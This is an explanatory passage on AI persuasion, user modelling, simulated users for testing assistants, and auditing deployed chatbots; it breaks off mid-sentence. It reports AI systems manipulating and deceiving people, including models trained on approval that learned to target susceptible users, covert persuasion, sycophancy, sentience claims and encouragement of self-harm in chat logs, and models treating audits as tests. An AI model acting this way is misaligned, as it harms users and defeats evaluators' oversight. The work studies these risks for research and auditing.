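People can also differ in how they respond to the same evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used several mathematical descriptions of such differences to build simulated targets. One of them, Grether's model, modifies Bayes' rule. For a question with two possible answers, it can be written as

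$$\text{new odds} = (\text{strength of the evidence})^{\beta} \times (\text{old odds})^{\alpha}$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if the claim were false. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that her tiredness will pass, or odds of 0.25, and then reads evidence with a strength of 4. By Bayes' rule, her new odds are 1, or a 50% chance. If she underreacts to evidence, with $\beta$ = 0.5, the evidence counts as 2 instead of 4 and she reaches only 33%. A persuader who knew this could offer her more evidence.

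The researchers trained small models to argue the prosecution's case in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Training against several kinds of simulated decision-maker, instead of only Bayesian ones, increased the average change in belief by 2.5% to 12%. The improvement held when the target was GPT-5-mini, but the researchers did not test the models on real people. This shows that training against varied targets makes the models more persuasive, but they may have learned arguments that work on every kind of target rather than how to recognise each kind.

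The reward model in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* could also have favoured replies that suited the person, even without a profile, because it read the conversation so far before choosing a reply. For open models, it increased persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 factual claims per conversation. Comparisons between prompts suggest that each extra claim goes with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so the added claims would account for 0.35 of the 2.3 points. This is a rough calculation, and the rest may come from better general arguments rather than tailoring. A tester could hide the person's messages from the reward model and measure how much of the gain remains.

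### Many facts in place of the right fact

If the number of claims matters so much, a model may be able to persuade a person without predicting which argument will work on them. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of changing Anna's mind. A persuader who understood her perfectly would need only one claim. A model that chose claims without understanding her would have a 46% chance of including at least one that worked if it made 12 claims, and an 85% chance if it made 37.

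Those are the average numbers of claims that AI systems made when writing at human speed and at their own speed, in experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. AI systems moved opinions by 13.9 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. After the researchers coached the debaters with the AI that beat them, the debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points.

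The AI lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before each reply, as the debaters had. A better understanding of its partners doesn't easily explain the unrestricted AI's advantage, because the restricted AI could still read their messages. However, the restrictions also left the AI less room to use what it understood, so user modelling may still have contributed.

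In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, the partner's values, or open questions and careful listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than those in which the persuader relied on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so those who tried to understand their partners may have differed in other ways.

These experiments test persuasion rather than user modelling, because they did not vary what the persuader knew about the other person. They do show that persuasion can change donations as well as opinions. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points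 to 1.9 after five to ten months.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, suggests that facts help an AI persuade people, but that their number isn't all that matters. Telling the AI to be concise cut its text by half and its factual claims by about a third, with no clear loss of persuasion. Telling it to avoid evidence and reasoned argument reduced the persuasive effect by about 7 points. The comparison can't show whether the AI chose its facts to suit the person. To test that, a researcher would have to give some participants the facts chosen for someone else.

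### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. Outside an experiment, Anna may never raise the subject someone wants to change her mind about, and a chatbot that keeps bringing it up will look suspicious.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For a randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

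Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no measure of support for payments of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot produced a shift of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create them. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject.

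Lack of opportunity doesn't explain the whole difference. The estimated effect on people who received a covert argument because of their assignment was only 0.068. But covert mentions had a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while covert arguments could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert group's shift was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure, though whether people had a recent opening depended on their own behaviour.

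The experiment provides little evidence about whether having information about participants made the chatbot more persuasive. The chatbot had each person's view on basic income, and many participants had brought a summary of their preferences from the AI they normally used. But they brought these summaries before the researchers assigned them to groups, so the summaries were available in all groups. A test of user modelling would run the covert chatbot with the summaries for some people and without them for others.

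*Tailored to you* (2026) varied personalisation in a five-day study in which 992 participants asked a model for advice every day. The model used their earlier conversations, their survey answers, or no personal information. Personalisation changed people's attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. These changes are not themselves persuasion, but a model that gets people to share more has more information to use when it tries to persuade them.

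### How people respond to an AI persuader

A user's beliefs about the assistant can also affect persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

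In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinions or its position was fixed. They apparently saw little point in arguing with it. This effect comes from what users believe about the AI, not from the AI's model of them. It also suggests that experiments concealing the AI's identity, including MindGames and the contest with debaters, may understate how persuasive a familiar assistant would be.

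Two studies got different results from telling people that an AI was trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a campaign chatbot's purpose reduced persuasion by 6.8 points and led people to argue back more. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their belief in a conspiracy theory had no detectable effect. However, the 95% interval included a reduction of about 6 points, so the two results may be closer than they look.

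These findings mean that a test of user modelling has to give every group the same description of its conversation partner. If only the personalised chatbot introduces itself as an assistant that knows the user, a difference between the groups may come from the introduction.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Knowing Anna better could help an assistant persuade her honestly or manipulate her. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's ability to reason.

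Suppose the assistant knows that Anna's daughter pays for her tablets. It could tell Anna about a cheaper version, which gives her a reason she can check. Or it could tell her that stopping now would prove she doesn't care about her daughter's sacrifices. Both replies depend on the same correct fact about Anna, so we can't distinguish them by measuring how well the assistant models her. Measuring how much she changes her mind wouldn't distinguish them either. In MindGames, a persuader can win without saying anything false, by withholding the facts that would lead the target to a better choice.

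The DeepMind study therefore measured the model's methods and their effects separately. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and food supplements. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

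On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers asked it to use one, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the two conditions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. On investments and supplements, the instruction to manipulate had some additional effect on beliefs.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The study tests manipulation but not user modelling, since the researchers leave highly personalised techniques to future work. The comparison with cards also can't separate the effect of manipulation from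 the effect of having a conversation.

### Learning whom to manipulate

The DeepMind researchers told the model to manipulate, but training could produce the same behaviour without anyone asking for it. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train an assistant on its users' thumbs-up ratings, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the others.

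A calculation shows why training can favour manipulating only susceptible users. Suppose 70% of users approve of an honest reply, while 95% of susceptible users and 20% of everyone else approve of a manipulative one. If 2% of users are susceptible, manipulating everyone lowers average approval from 70% to 21.5%, but manipulating only the susceptible users raises it to 70.5%. The gain is tiny, but training that rewards approval will push the model towards targeting those users.

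This comes closer to testing user modelling than most persuasion experiments do, because the model behaved differently with different kinds of user. But the behaviour doesn't require planning theory of mind, because a model could learn that certain phrases tend to come from users who approve of flattery without representing why they approve of it. The users were also simulated, so the result shows what this kind of training can teach a model but not how often commercial assistants behave this way.

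An evaluator who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users, and an average score would barely change if two of the conversations went badly. Comparing replies to matched users is more informative. In one version of the conversation, Anna asks whether she should keep taking the tablets. In the other, she adds that she lives alone and always does what the assistant tells her. The added sentence may justify more care, such as suggesting that she speak to her pharmacist, but not more flattery, more pressure or weaker evidence.

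## Testing an assistant with simulated users

Real people can't have the same conversation twice without remembering the first, so it is hard to get matched conversations from them. A user simulator can start from the same point with every assistant. Simulated users are also cheaper. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) estimates that human participants in behavioural research cost at least 90 times as much.

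Simulating the user also lets the tester check the assistant's understanding against a known profile. The tester writes a hidden profile and a goal for a language model, which plays the user and talks to the assistant for several turns. Anna's profile might say that she believes her tiredness is permanent, is close to giving up her medicine and dislikes making a fuss. Her instructions are to start by asking whether it is normal to be this tired, and to mention the rest only if the assistant asks. The assistant sees only her messages. Afterwards the tester scores whether the assistant can describe what is in the profile and, separately, whether it helped with her decision about the medicine, which she hadn't brought up herself.

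### Requests and unstated needs

*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) is a large test of this kind, with 120 simulated users and ten events in the life of each. The profiles cover demographics, personality and lasting preferences. The events are based on records of where real people went in New York and Tokyo and the weather that day, so each request has a setting. Before writing a message, the simulator checks whether the assistant is repeating itself, picks an emotion for the user and determines whether the user will continue the conversation.

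In one conversation, a man at a gym asked how to burn fat. He wanted something low-impact, such as swimming, but didn't say so. The assistant recommended strength training and intervals without asking what he preferred. When he finally wrote that he didn't want to run or do high-impact workouts, it told him to choose exercises he felt comfortable with.

Three language models graded the assistants, and the researchers converted their average marks to a scale from 0 to 100. These are some of the results:

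| Assistant | Met the stated request | Met the unstated need | Recovered the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.9 | 48.9 | 60.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.0 | 46.5 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.5 | 50.8 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 75.8 | 58.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.3 | 47.4 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.0 | 30.0 | 60.7 |

All the models scored 18 to 28 points lower on unstated needs. Recovering the user's profile was a poor predictor of meeting those needs. Gemma 3 12B recovered the profile about as well as GPT-5 did but scored 19 points lower on unstated needs. Asking more questions didn't guarantee a higher score either. Claude ended 51% of its replies with a question and GPT-5 only 17%, yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher.

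Some of the gap may come from the test. Two experts judged 96% of a sample of unstated needs to be reasonable, meaning that a real person could have them, but this doesn't show that anyone could have worked them out from the conversation. If people who played the assistant also scored around 50, the models would have little room to improve. The models tested date from 2025.

Duan and colleagues then gave the assistants earlier conversations with the same user. As the history grew, scores for stated requests held steady, but scores for unstated needs fell. Having the assistant keep a running summary of the user's preferences helped some models recover them but did not help others. So even an accurate saved profile may not be enough for an assistant to infer what Anna needs today.

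### Writing down the user's state of mind

The answer key can also track the user's state from turn to turn. *Mind2Dialogue* generates each user message from a hidden state, and a second model, called the Oracle, receives the same state before it writes the assistant's reply. If Anna's state includes the belief that her tiredness is permanent, the Oracle can address that belief even though she has never expressed it. *Mind2Dialogue* then trains an ordinary assistant on the Oracle's replies without showing it the state. Because the Oracle has the state, the assistant doesn't learn the wrong guesses a teacher model would make if it had to infer the state from Anna's messages.

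Training on these conversations made three small open models 27 to 41 percentage points better at writing replies that respected a user's preferences. Two of the three also improved on every test of reasoning about beliefs and actions, while the third got worse on some. These were existing benchmarks, so the gains weren't measured by the simulator itself, but they weren't measured with real users either. The researchers describe the states as control variables, not as measurements of anyone's mind. The answer key is correct by definition about the simulated Anna, but if the simulator makes nearly every tired patient anxious, a model trained on its conversations will learn to expect anxiety in real tired patients.

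In *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) started instead from existing conversations about emotional support, charity donations, recommendations and everyday subjects. Their procedure summarised each speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions over the whole conversation, then assigned them to individual turns. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, CogWM, on about 150,000 of these turns to generate both the speaker's mental state and their words.

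CogWM predicted the user's emotion correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 36.4% for GPT-5.5. But the test labels came from the same procedure as CogWM's training labels, so training on similar labels may explain part of its lead. Human checkers judged roughly a quarter of the labels for beliefs, desires and intentions to be wrong (precision 0.77). Their check also only compares one interpretation of a conversation with another, because the data don't record what the speakers believed.

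The written states let a tester see at what point in a conversation an assistant helped. For example, one assistant may calm a worried user after the second message and another only after the tenth. But in the charity conversations, a higher score means the user has moved closer to donating, so an assistant that used guilt effectively could outscore an honest one.

### A good assistant can be a bad user

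Most developers who train assistants on simulated conversations still have another assistant play the user, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by having 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. When GPT-4o played the customer, about 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulated customers also supplied more details at once and complained less about mistakes.

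The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The researchers call this an "easy mode". Developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error depends on the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

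More capable models aren't reliably better at simulating users. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open models answer a question and then continue the conversation in the user's role. Another model judged whether each continuation was a genuine follow-up, such as a query about one step of the answer. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 42% for the smallest model to 97% for the largest. Yet with randomness turned off, five of the eight Qwen3.5 models never produced a genuine follow-up to a maths answer. Failures included repeating the original question and carrying on as the assistant.

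With more randomness, the 27-billion-parameter version followed up 22% of the time, so it could produce such messages, but they were rarely its most likely output. Larger versions still didn't consistently follow up more often. On an instruction-following test, the versions with 9, 27 and 397 billion parameters followed up 36%, 31% and 44% of the time.

A satisfied person often writes nothing after a correct answer. These models also had no profile to act out, and they might simulate users better with proper instructions. The study is good evidence only against picking a simulator by its benchmark scores.

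Kang blames post-training. A base model, which hasn't been through that stage, has learned to continue text by millions of people, including vague, rude and distracted ones. Post-training narrows this range to the voice of a helpful assistant, so when a developer tells that assistant to play a user, it produces an assistant's idea of a user. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes the same argument.

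Kang compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models. On Reddit conversations, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave a typical probability of 7.5% to each word, or part of a word, that people wrote next, while the post-trained version gave 1.2%. In a travel-planning task, post-trained models mentioned between 2.8 and 6.6 of their assigned preferences per message, depending on the model family, while base models mentioned about one, as people did. For example, when asked how they were, a person answered "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." and a post-trained model replied with requirements for its trip. Kang notes that the preference counts exaggerate the difference, because post-trained models tend to copy the wording of their instructions and a copied preference is easier to spot.

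In Kang's proposed Tandem model, a base model writes several possible messages and an assistant model chooses one without rewriting it. In a comparison, its conversations moved between requests, answers and other steps more like human conversations than those produced by either kind of model alone.

These tests show that base models write more like people, but not that they lead to better conclusions about assistants, which also requires the simulator to stick to its profile. In the customer-service study, the four models specially trained to imitate users or characters scored between 47 and 67 on the study's 100-point index of realism. The best general model scored 76, and people scored 93. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the agent's low success with the specialised models to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

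### The choice of training conversations

Developers who train a simulator on real conversations have to choose which conversations to use. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) compared seven public collections. Some came from free chatbots, some from people who had chosen to share their chats, and one from paid workers. A classifier that saw only the users' messages identified which collection they came from 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Matching pairs of collections by topic, purpose and length barely reduced its accuracy.

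The researchers trained a separate simulator on each collection. Even when two simulators had the same goals and talked to the same assistant, a classifier trained on the real conversations could tell them apart better than chance. The simulators then gave two assistants maths problems, revealing each problem over several short messages. The table shows how often each assistant answered correctly with four of the seven simulators.

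| Simulator's training conversations | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Difference, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M | 9.6% | 10.0% | −0.4 ± 2.6 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 18.2% | 17.6% | 0.6 ± 3.7 |
| ShareChat | 26.8% | 22.0% | 4.8 ± 4.5 |
| ShareGPT | 24.8% | 14.4% | 10.4 ± 4.0 |

A developer using the WildChat simulator would conclude that the assistants were equally good, while one using the ShareGPT simulator would conclude that Qwen was clearly better. The training conversations therefore changed the conclusion, but they didn't reliably reverse the ranking. Qwen was behind in only one comparison, by a difference that could easily be chance, and it was ahead on programming problems with all seven simulators.

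### Checking a simulator against real conversations

Developers often check a simulator by having another language model rate how realistic it is. These ratings can differ from people's. When Duan and colleagues removed the step in which their simulator infers the user's emotion, model judges lowered its score for consistency with the profile from 96 to 87, while human raters lowered it only from 95 to 94. Neither group compared the simulator's messages with those of real users.

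More elaborate checks can fail too. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave simulators ten faults, such as dropping the user's requirements, approving broken work or favouring one assistant. They then applied four existing sets of checks, the best of which caught six faults. None caught the favouritism, although it changed the assistants' ranking. One set nearly always scored groups of simulated users that approved broken work higher than normal groups.

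The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but the researchers designed them after seeing what the other checks missed. Even these checks were much better at judging groups of conversations than single ones. Two errors can also cancel out. The study's normal simulator talked for longer than people did, so ending its conversations too early made it look more realistic on some measures.

Someone validating a simulator for a particular assistant could work through these steps:

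1. Collect conversations with people like the assistant's users, and keep them out of the simulator's training. Suh and Chang's simulators all looked best on new conversations from the collection they had trained on.
2. Compare simulated users with real ones as a group. Include message length, when they reveal information, how they react to mistakes and when they stop. Compare the variety as well as the averages.
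3. Check that each simulated user keeps to the profile's goal, requirements and manner, and doesn't invent facts, as some of PresenceBench's did.
4. Repeat the comparison for different groups of users, and for easy and hard tasks.
5. Add deliberate faults to the simulator and see whether the checks notice.
6. Rank several assistants with the simulator and with people, and compare the two orders.

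The last step needs some assistants of similar quality, because almost any simulator can tell a very good assistant from a very bad one. *AutoSim* (2026) compared a simulator's ranking of twelve search systems with an established ranking. About 83% of pairs were in the same order in both. Among the six systems closest in quality, about 67% of pairs were in the same order on one year's data, which could be due to chance, and 93% were on the next year's.

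A correct ranking isn't evidence that the simulated user is realistic. A judge that had no user profile and rated only the relevance of the search results ranked the systems about as well as the simulated user did.

### Two simulators with opposite results

An invented example shows how simulators could reverse the ranking of two assistants. Assistant A answers patients' questions immediately, while assistant B first asks what prompted them. Some patients mention their real worry in the first message, and others only if asked. The table shows how often each assistant helps with that worry. B does slightly worse with patients who volunteer it, because some of them lose patience with its question.

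| Patients | Helped by A | Helped by B |
|---|---|---|
| Open: mention the worry at once | 80% | 70% |
| Reserved: mention it only if asked | 30% | 60% |

Suppose A helps 80% of open patients and 30% of the others, while B helps 70% and 60%. If a chatty simulator makes 90% of patients open, A helps 75% of all patients and B helps 69%. If a quieter simulator makes only 30% of them open, A helps 45% and B helps 63%. Running either simulator more times would only make the developer more confident in that simulator's winner.

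The two assistants tie when 75% of patients are open, so the developer needs to know whether the real share is above or below 75%. Suppose 60 real patients each start a conversation, and 24 of them (40%) mention their worry in the first message. The 95% interval is roughly 28% to 52%, well below 75%, which favours B. If 40% of patients are open, A would help 50% of patients and B would help 64%.

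The same 60 people couldn't have settled the question by trying the assistants directly. With 30 patients per assistant, the margin of error on a 14-point difference would be about ±25 points. The developer would need around 190 patients per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The small sample is useful because it tests the one assumption the simulators disagree on. This approach still relies on the success rates in the table, so the developer should also read the conversations to check whether reserved patients open up when B asks.

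Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour. Developers can use simulators to compare many assistants, then test them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and report whether the ranking stays the same.

### One model family in every role

A simulated test can become circular when related models play the user, the assistant and the judge. Suppose a family of models tends to assume that tired patients want reassurance. The assistant will offer it, the simulated patient will respond well, and the judge will give the conversation high marks, even if every real patient would have wanted facts.

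LifeSim has some of this overlap. Qwen3-32B played all the users in the main tests and was also one of the three judges and one of the assistants under test. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the scenarios, and its two versions scored highest for meeting unstated needs. The overlap may not have mattered, since Qwen3-32B didn't come first and DeepSeek may be good at the task. Human annotators also agreed closely with the judges, which is some evidence against biased marking. But the annotators rated the same simulated conversations, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the users or scenarios suited particular assistants.

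Developers can look for favouritism by changing one role at a time. Suppose assistant X scores 70 and assistant Y scores 60 with a simulated user from model family X, but they score 62 and 64 with a user from family Y. If a judge from a third family marked all four sets of conversations, the switch from a 10-point lead for X to a 2-point deficit must come from the change of user. Reporting only the first pair of scores would make X look better than the evidence supports.

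The judge's ratings also need checking. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared models' ratings with people's ratings of the same conversations, and tested whether each model overrated replies from its own assistant. *AutoSim* replaced its judge with one from another model family, and the ranking barely changed.

Using several model families doesn't remove errors that the families share. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the broad differences from people were similar across their 31 simulators. Every model in a varied panel could therefore simulate patients who announce their worries in the first message, when most real patients wait to be asked.

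## Auditing an assistant that people already use

A developer testing an assistant on simulated patients can keep its model, instructions and stored information the same throughout. An outside auditor checking how a commercial assistant treats Anna controls little more than the messages they send.

An auditor can't see much of what affects the answers a user gets. The developer's hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt, come before anything the user types. Saved memories add material from earlier conversations, including guesses about the user. Audits of ChatGPT's memory, cited in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, found both personal and inferred attributes. An outsider also can't access a closed model's activations, and so can't use probes or steering.

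The product also keeps changing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, came out on 1 September. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November. An audit that took three months could have covered three different models. Smaller updates matter too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

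### Five kinds of evidence

In the talk mentioned earlier, Gausen lists five ways to measure influence, roughly in order of cost. The table starts with the cheapest.

| Evidence | What the tester does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | Sends requests that the assistant should refuse | Whether the assistant agrees to influence someone improperly | What it does when nobody asks it to |
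| Automated multi-turn test | Has a simulated user talk to the assistant | When in a conversation the behaviour appears | Whether real users would respond the same way |
| Red teaming | Has experts try to make the assistant misbehave | That a failure is possible | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Usage logs | Analyses real conversations | What the assistant wrote to real users | What those users would have done without it |
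| Randomised trial | Assigns people to different versions by chance | The average effect on people | Rare harms, and effects that appear after the trial |

Gausen says the first two are the most common, because developers can run them regularly. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, make a similar criticism of safety testing in general. They want researchers to measure how much more harm people can do with a model than with the tools they already have, which also requires comparing groups of people.

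Only the trial measures an effect on people. An automated test can count the manipulative sentences in a reply, but their effect on Anna depends on what she already believes, how long she has been talking to the assistant and why she came to it. In the Google DeepMind study, telling the model to manipulate made its replies on public policy more manipulative but did not detectably change more minds. Logs include real people, but if Anna stops taking her tablets after a conversation, we can't tell from the log whether she would have stopped anyway.

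Models can also recognise the cheaper tests as tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect.

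### Effects that take a month to appear

The AI Security Institute's trial of relationship-seeking assistants shows what a single session can miss. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used steering to make five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. They randomly assigned which version each person got, whether the person discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations.

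After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. Attachment, measured by how sad participants said they felt when the conversations ended, rose over the month in every group, but faster with warmer versions. Averaged over the month, this sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. People who had used the warm versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was not detectably better.

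Developers usually train assistants on preferences people express after a single exchange. A developer who did that here would have seen the 11-point lead and chosen a warm version.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at whether each participant's ratings rose or fell over the month. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern.

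Some of the evidence for "wanting" is less firm. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. They also talked to it on a schedule the researchers had set, so the trial doesn't show how much they would have used it by choice. At the end, 44% took the time to say goodbye to the AI, but on average the warm versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

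The results on memory matter most for claims about user modelling. People noticed when the model remembered earlier conversations, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 when it had none. Yet memory made no detectable difference to most outcomes, including how engaging people found the model. Among people whose model had no memory, those with warm versions rated it 13 points more personalised than those with cold ones. So Anna may feel that an assistant knows her only because it is friendly.

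### Chats from people who came to harm

Severe harm is too rare for a trial of this size to measure, and researchers couldn't ethically set out to cause it. They can instead study the chat logs of people who have already suffered it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people whose psychological harm from chatbots was reported by them or their families.

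The researchers recruited these people through a survey about harm from chatbots, a support group called the Human Line Project, word of mouth and journalists. They excluded logs that weren't in English, that they couldn't easily process or that showed no signs of delusion. Because every remaining participant showed signs of delusion, the study can't be used to estimate how common such cases are among users in general. It also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o.

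A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the messages using 28 categories, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. On a sample of 560 labels, it agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Errors matter more for rare categories. Gemini marked 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts, but two researchers read them all and found that only 82 did. They didn't read all the messages Gemini hadn't marked, so it may have missed others.

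The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely than usual to express it too, and to imply sentience. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after messages with romantic content. Romance may keep people talking, or the most absorbed users may be the ones who bring it up.

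Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 confirmed messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

The study gives two different figures for each of two main results, so anyone quoting it should check which one they are using. The share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy is "more than 80%" in the introduction and "more than 70%" beside a chart. The chart averages across participants, which may explain the gap. The chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases according to the introduction and a second chart, but in 17% according to the main text. The second chart gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbots *discouraged* violence, so the main text may use that figure by mistake.

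These logs record what the chatbots wrote, but not what they inferred about the users. A chatbot that told someone their theory would change physics may have inferred that this user wanted to hear it, or it may write that way to everyone. To find out, an auditor has to change something about the user and see whether the reply changes.

### Sending matched requests

A *matched-request audit* sends an assistant pairs of messages that are identical except for one cue about the user. The replies may differ, since the Behavioural Insights Team (2025) reports emerging evidence that models vary their refusals of dangerous requests with the user's perceived identity and show prejudice based on dialect.

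Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant gives vaguer medical answers to people with little schooling. The test message is Anna's question about whether it is normal to be this tired, and the outcome is whether the reply states how common tiredness is with her medicine. The audit could go like this:

1. **Write down the outcome and the analysis first.** Otherwise the auditor can search the replies for whatever happens to differ.
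2. **Write many requests, each in two versions.** One includes "I left school at 16" and the other "I finished university at 22". Everything else stays the same, including tone and spelling. The AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of users' messages affects how sycophantic models are, so a second difference could produce the result by itself.
3. **Add a harmless pair.** Two versions that differ only in what the user had for breakfast show how much replies vary after any small edit.
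4. **Use the product that customers use.** Developers also sell direct access to their models, but that route may lack the app's hidden instructions and memories.
5. **Start each request in a new conversation, with memory off.** If memory stays on, the first version can affect the answer to the second.
6. **Send the versions in random order over the same days.** An update halfway through will then affect both about equally. Record the date and the model's name each time.
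7. **Repeat each request,** because the same message can get a different answer each time.
8. **Hide the version from the graders.** This includes removing phrases such as "since you left school early" from the replies.
9. **Report the difference with its interval,** and run the audit again after a major update.

To test saved memories, the auditor turns memory on, mentions the cue in one conversation and asks the question in another. The auditor repeats this on a second account with the other cue.

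If the replies differ, the auditor can add a version in which someone else left school at 16, such as a neighbour who recommended the medicine. If the replies become just as vague, the assistant is reacting to the phrase and not to Anna.

A difference isn't always a fault. A fully informed user with less schooling might endorse a reply in plainer language, but would be unlikely to endorse one that left out how common the side effect is. The auditor should therefore choose an outcome that every user would want.

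### How many requests to send

Suppose the assistant gives the figure in 55% of replies to the graduate and 50% of replies to the early school leaver. The number of replies needed for each version is

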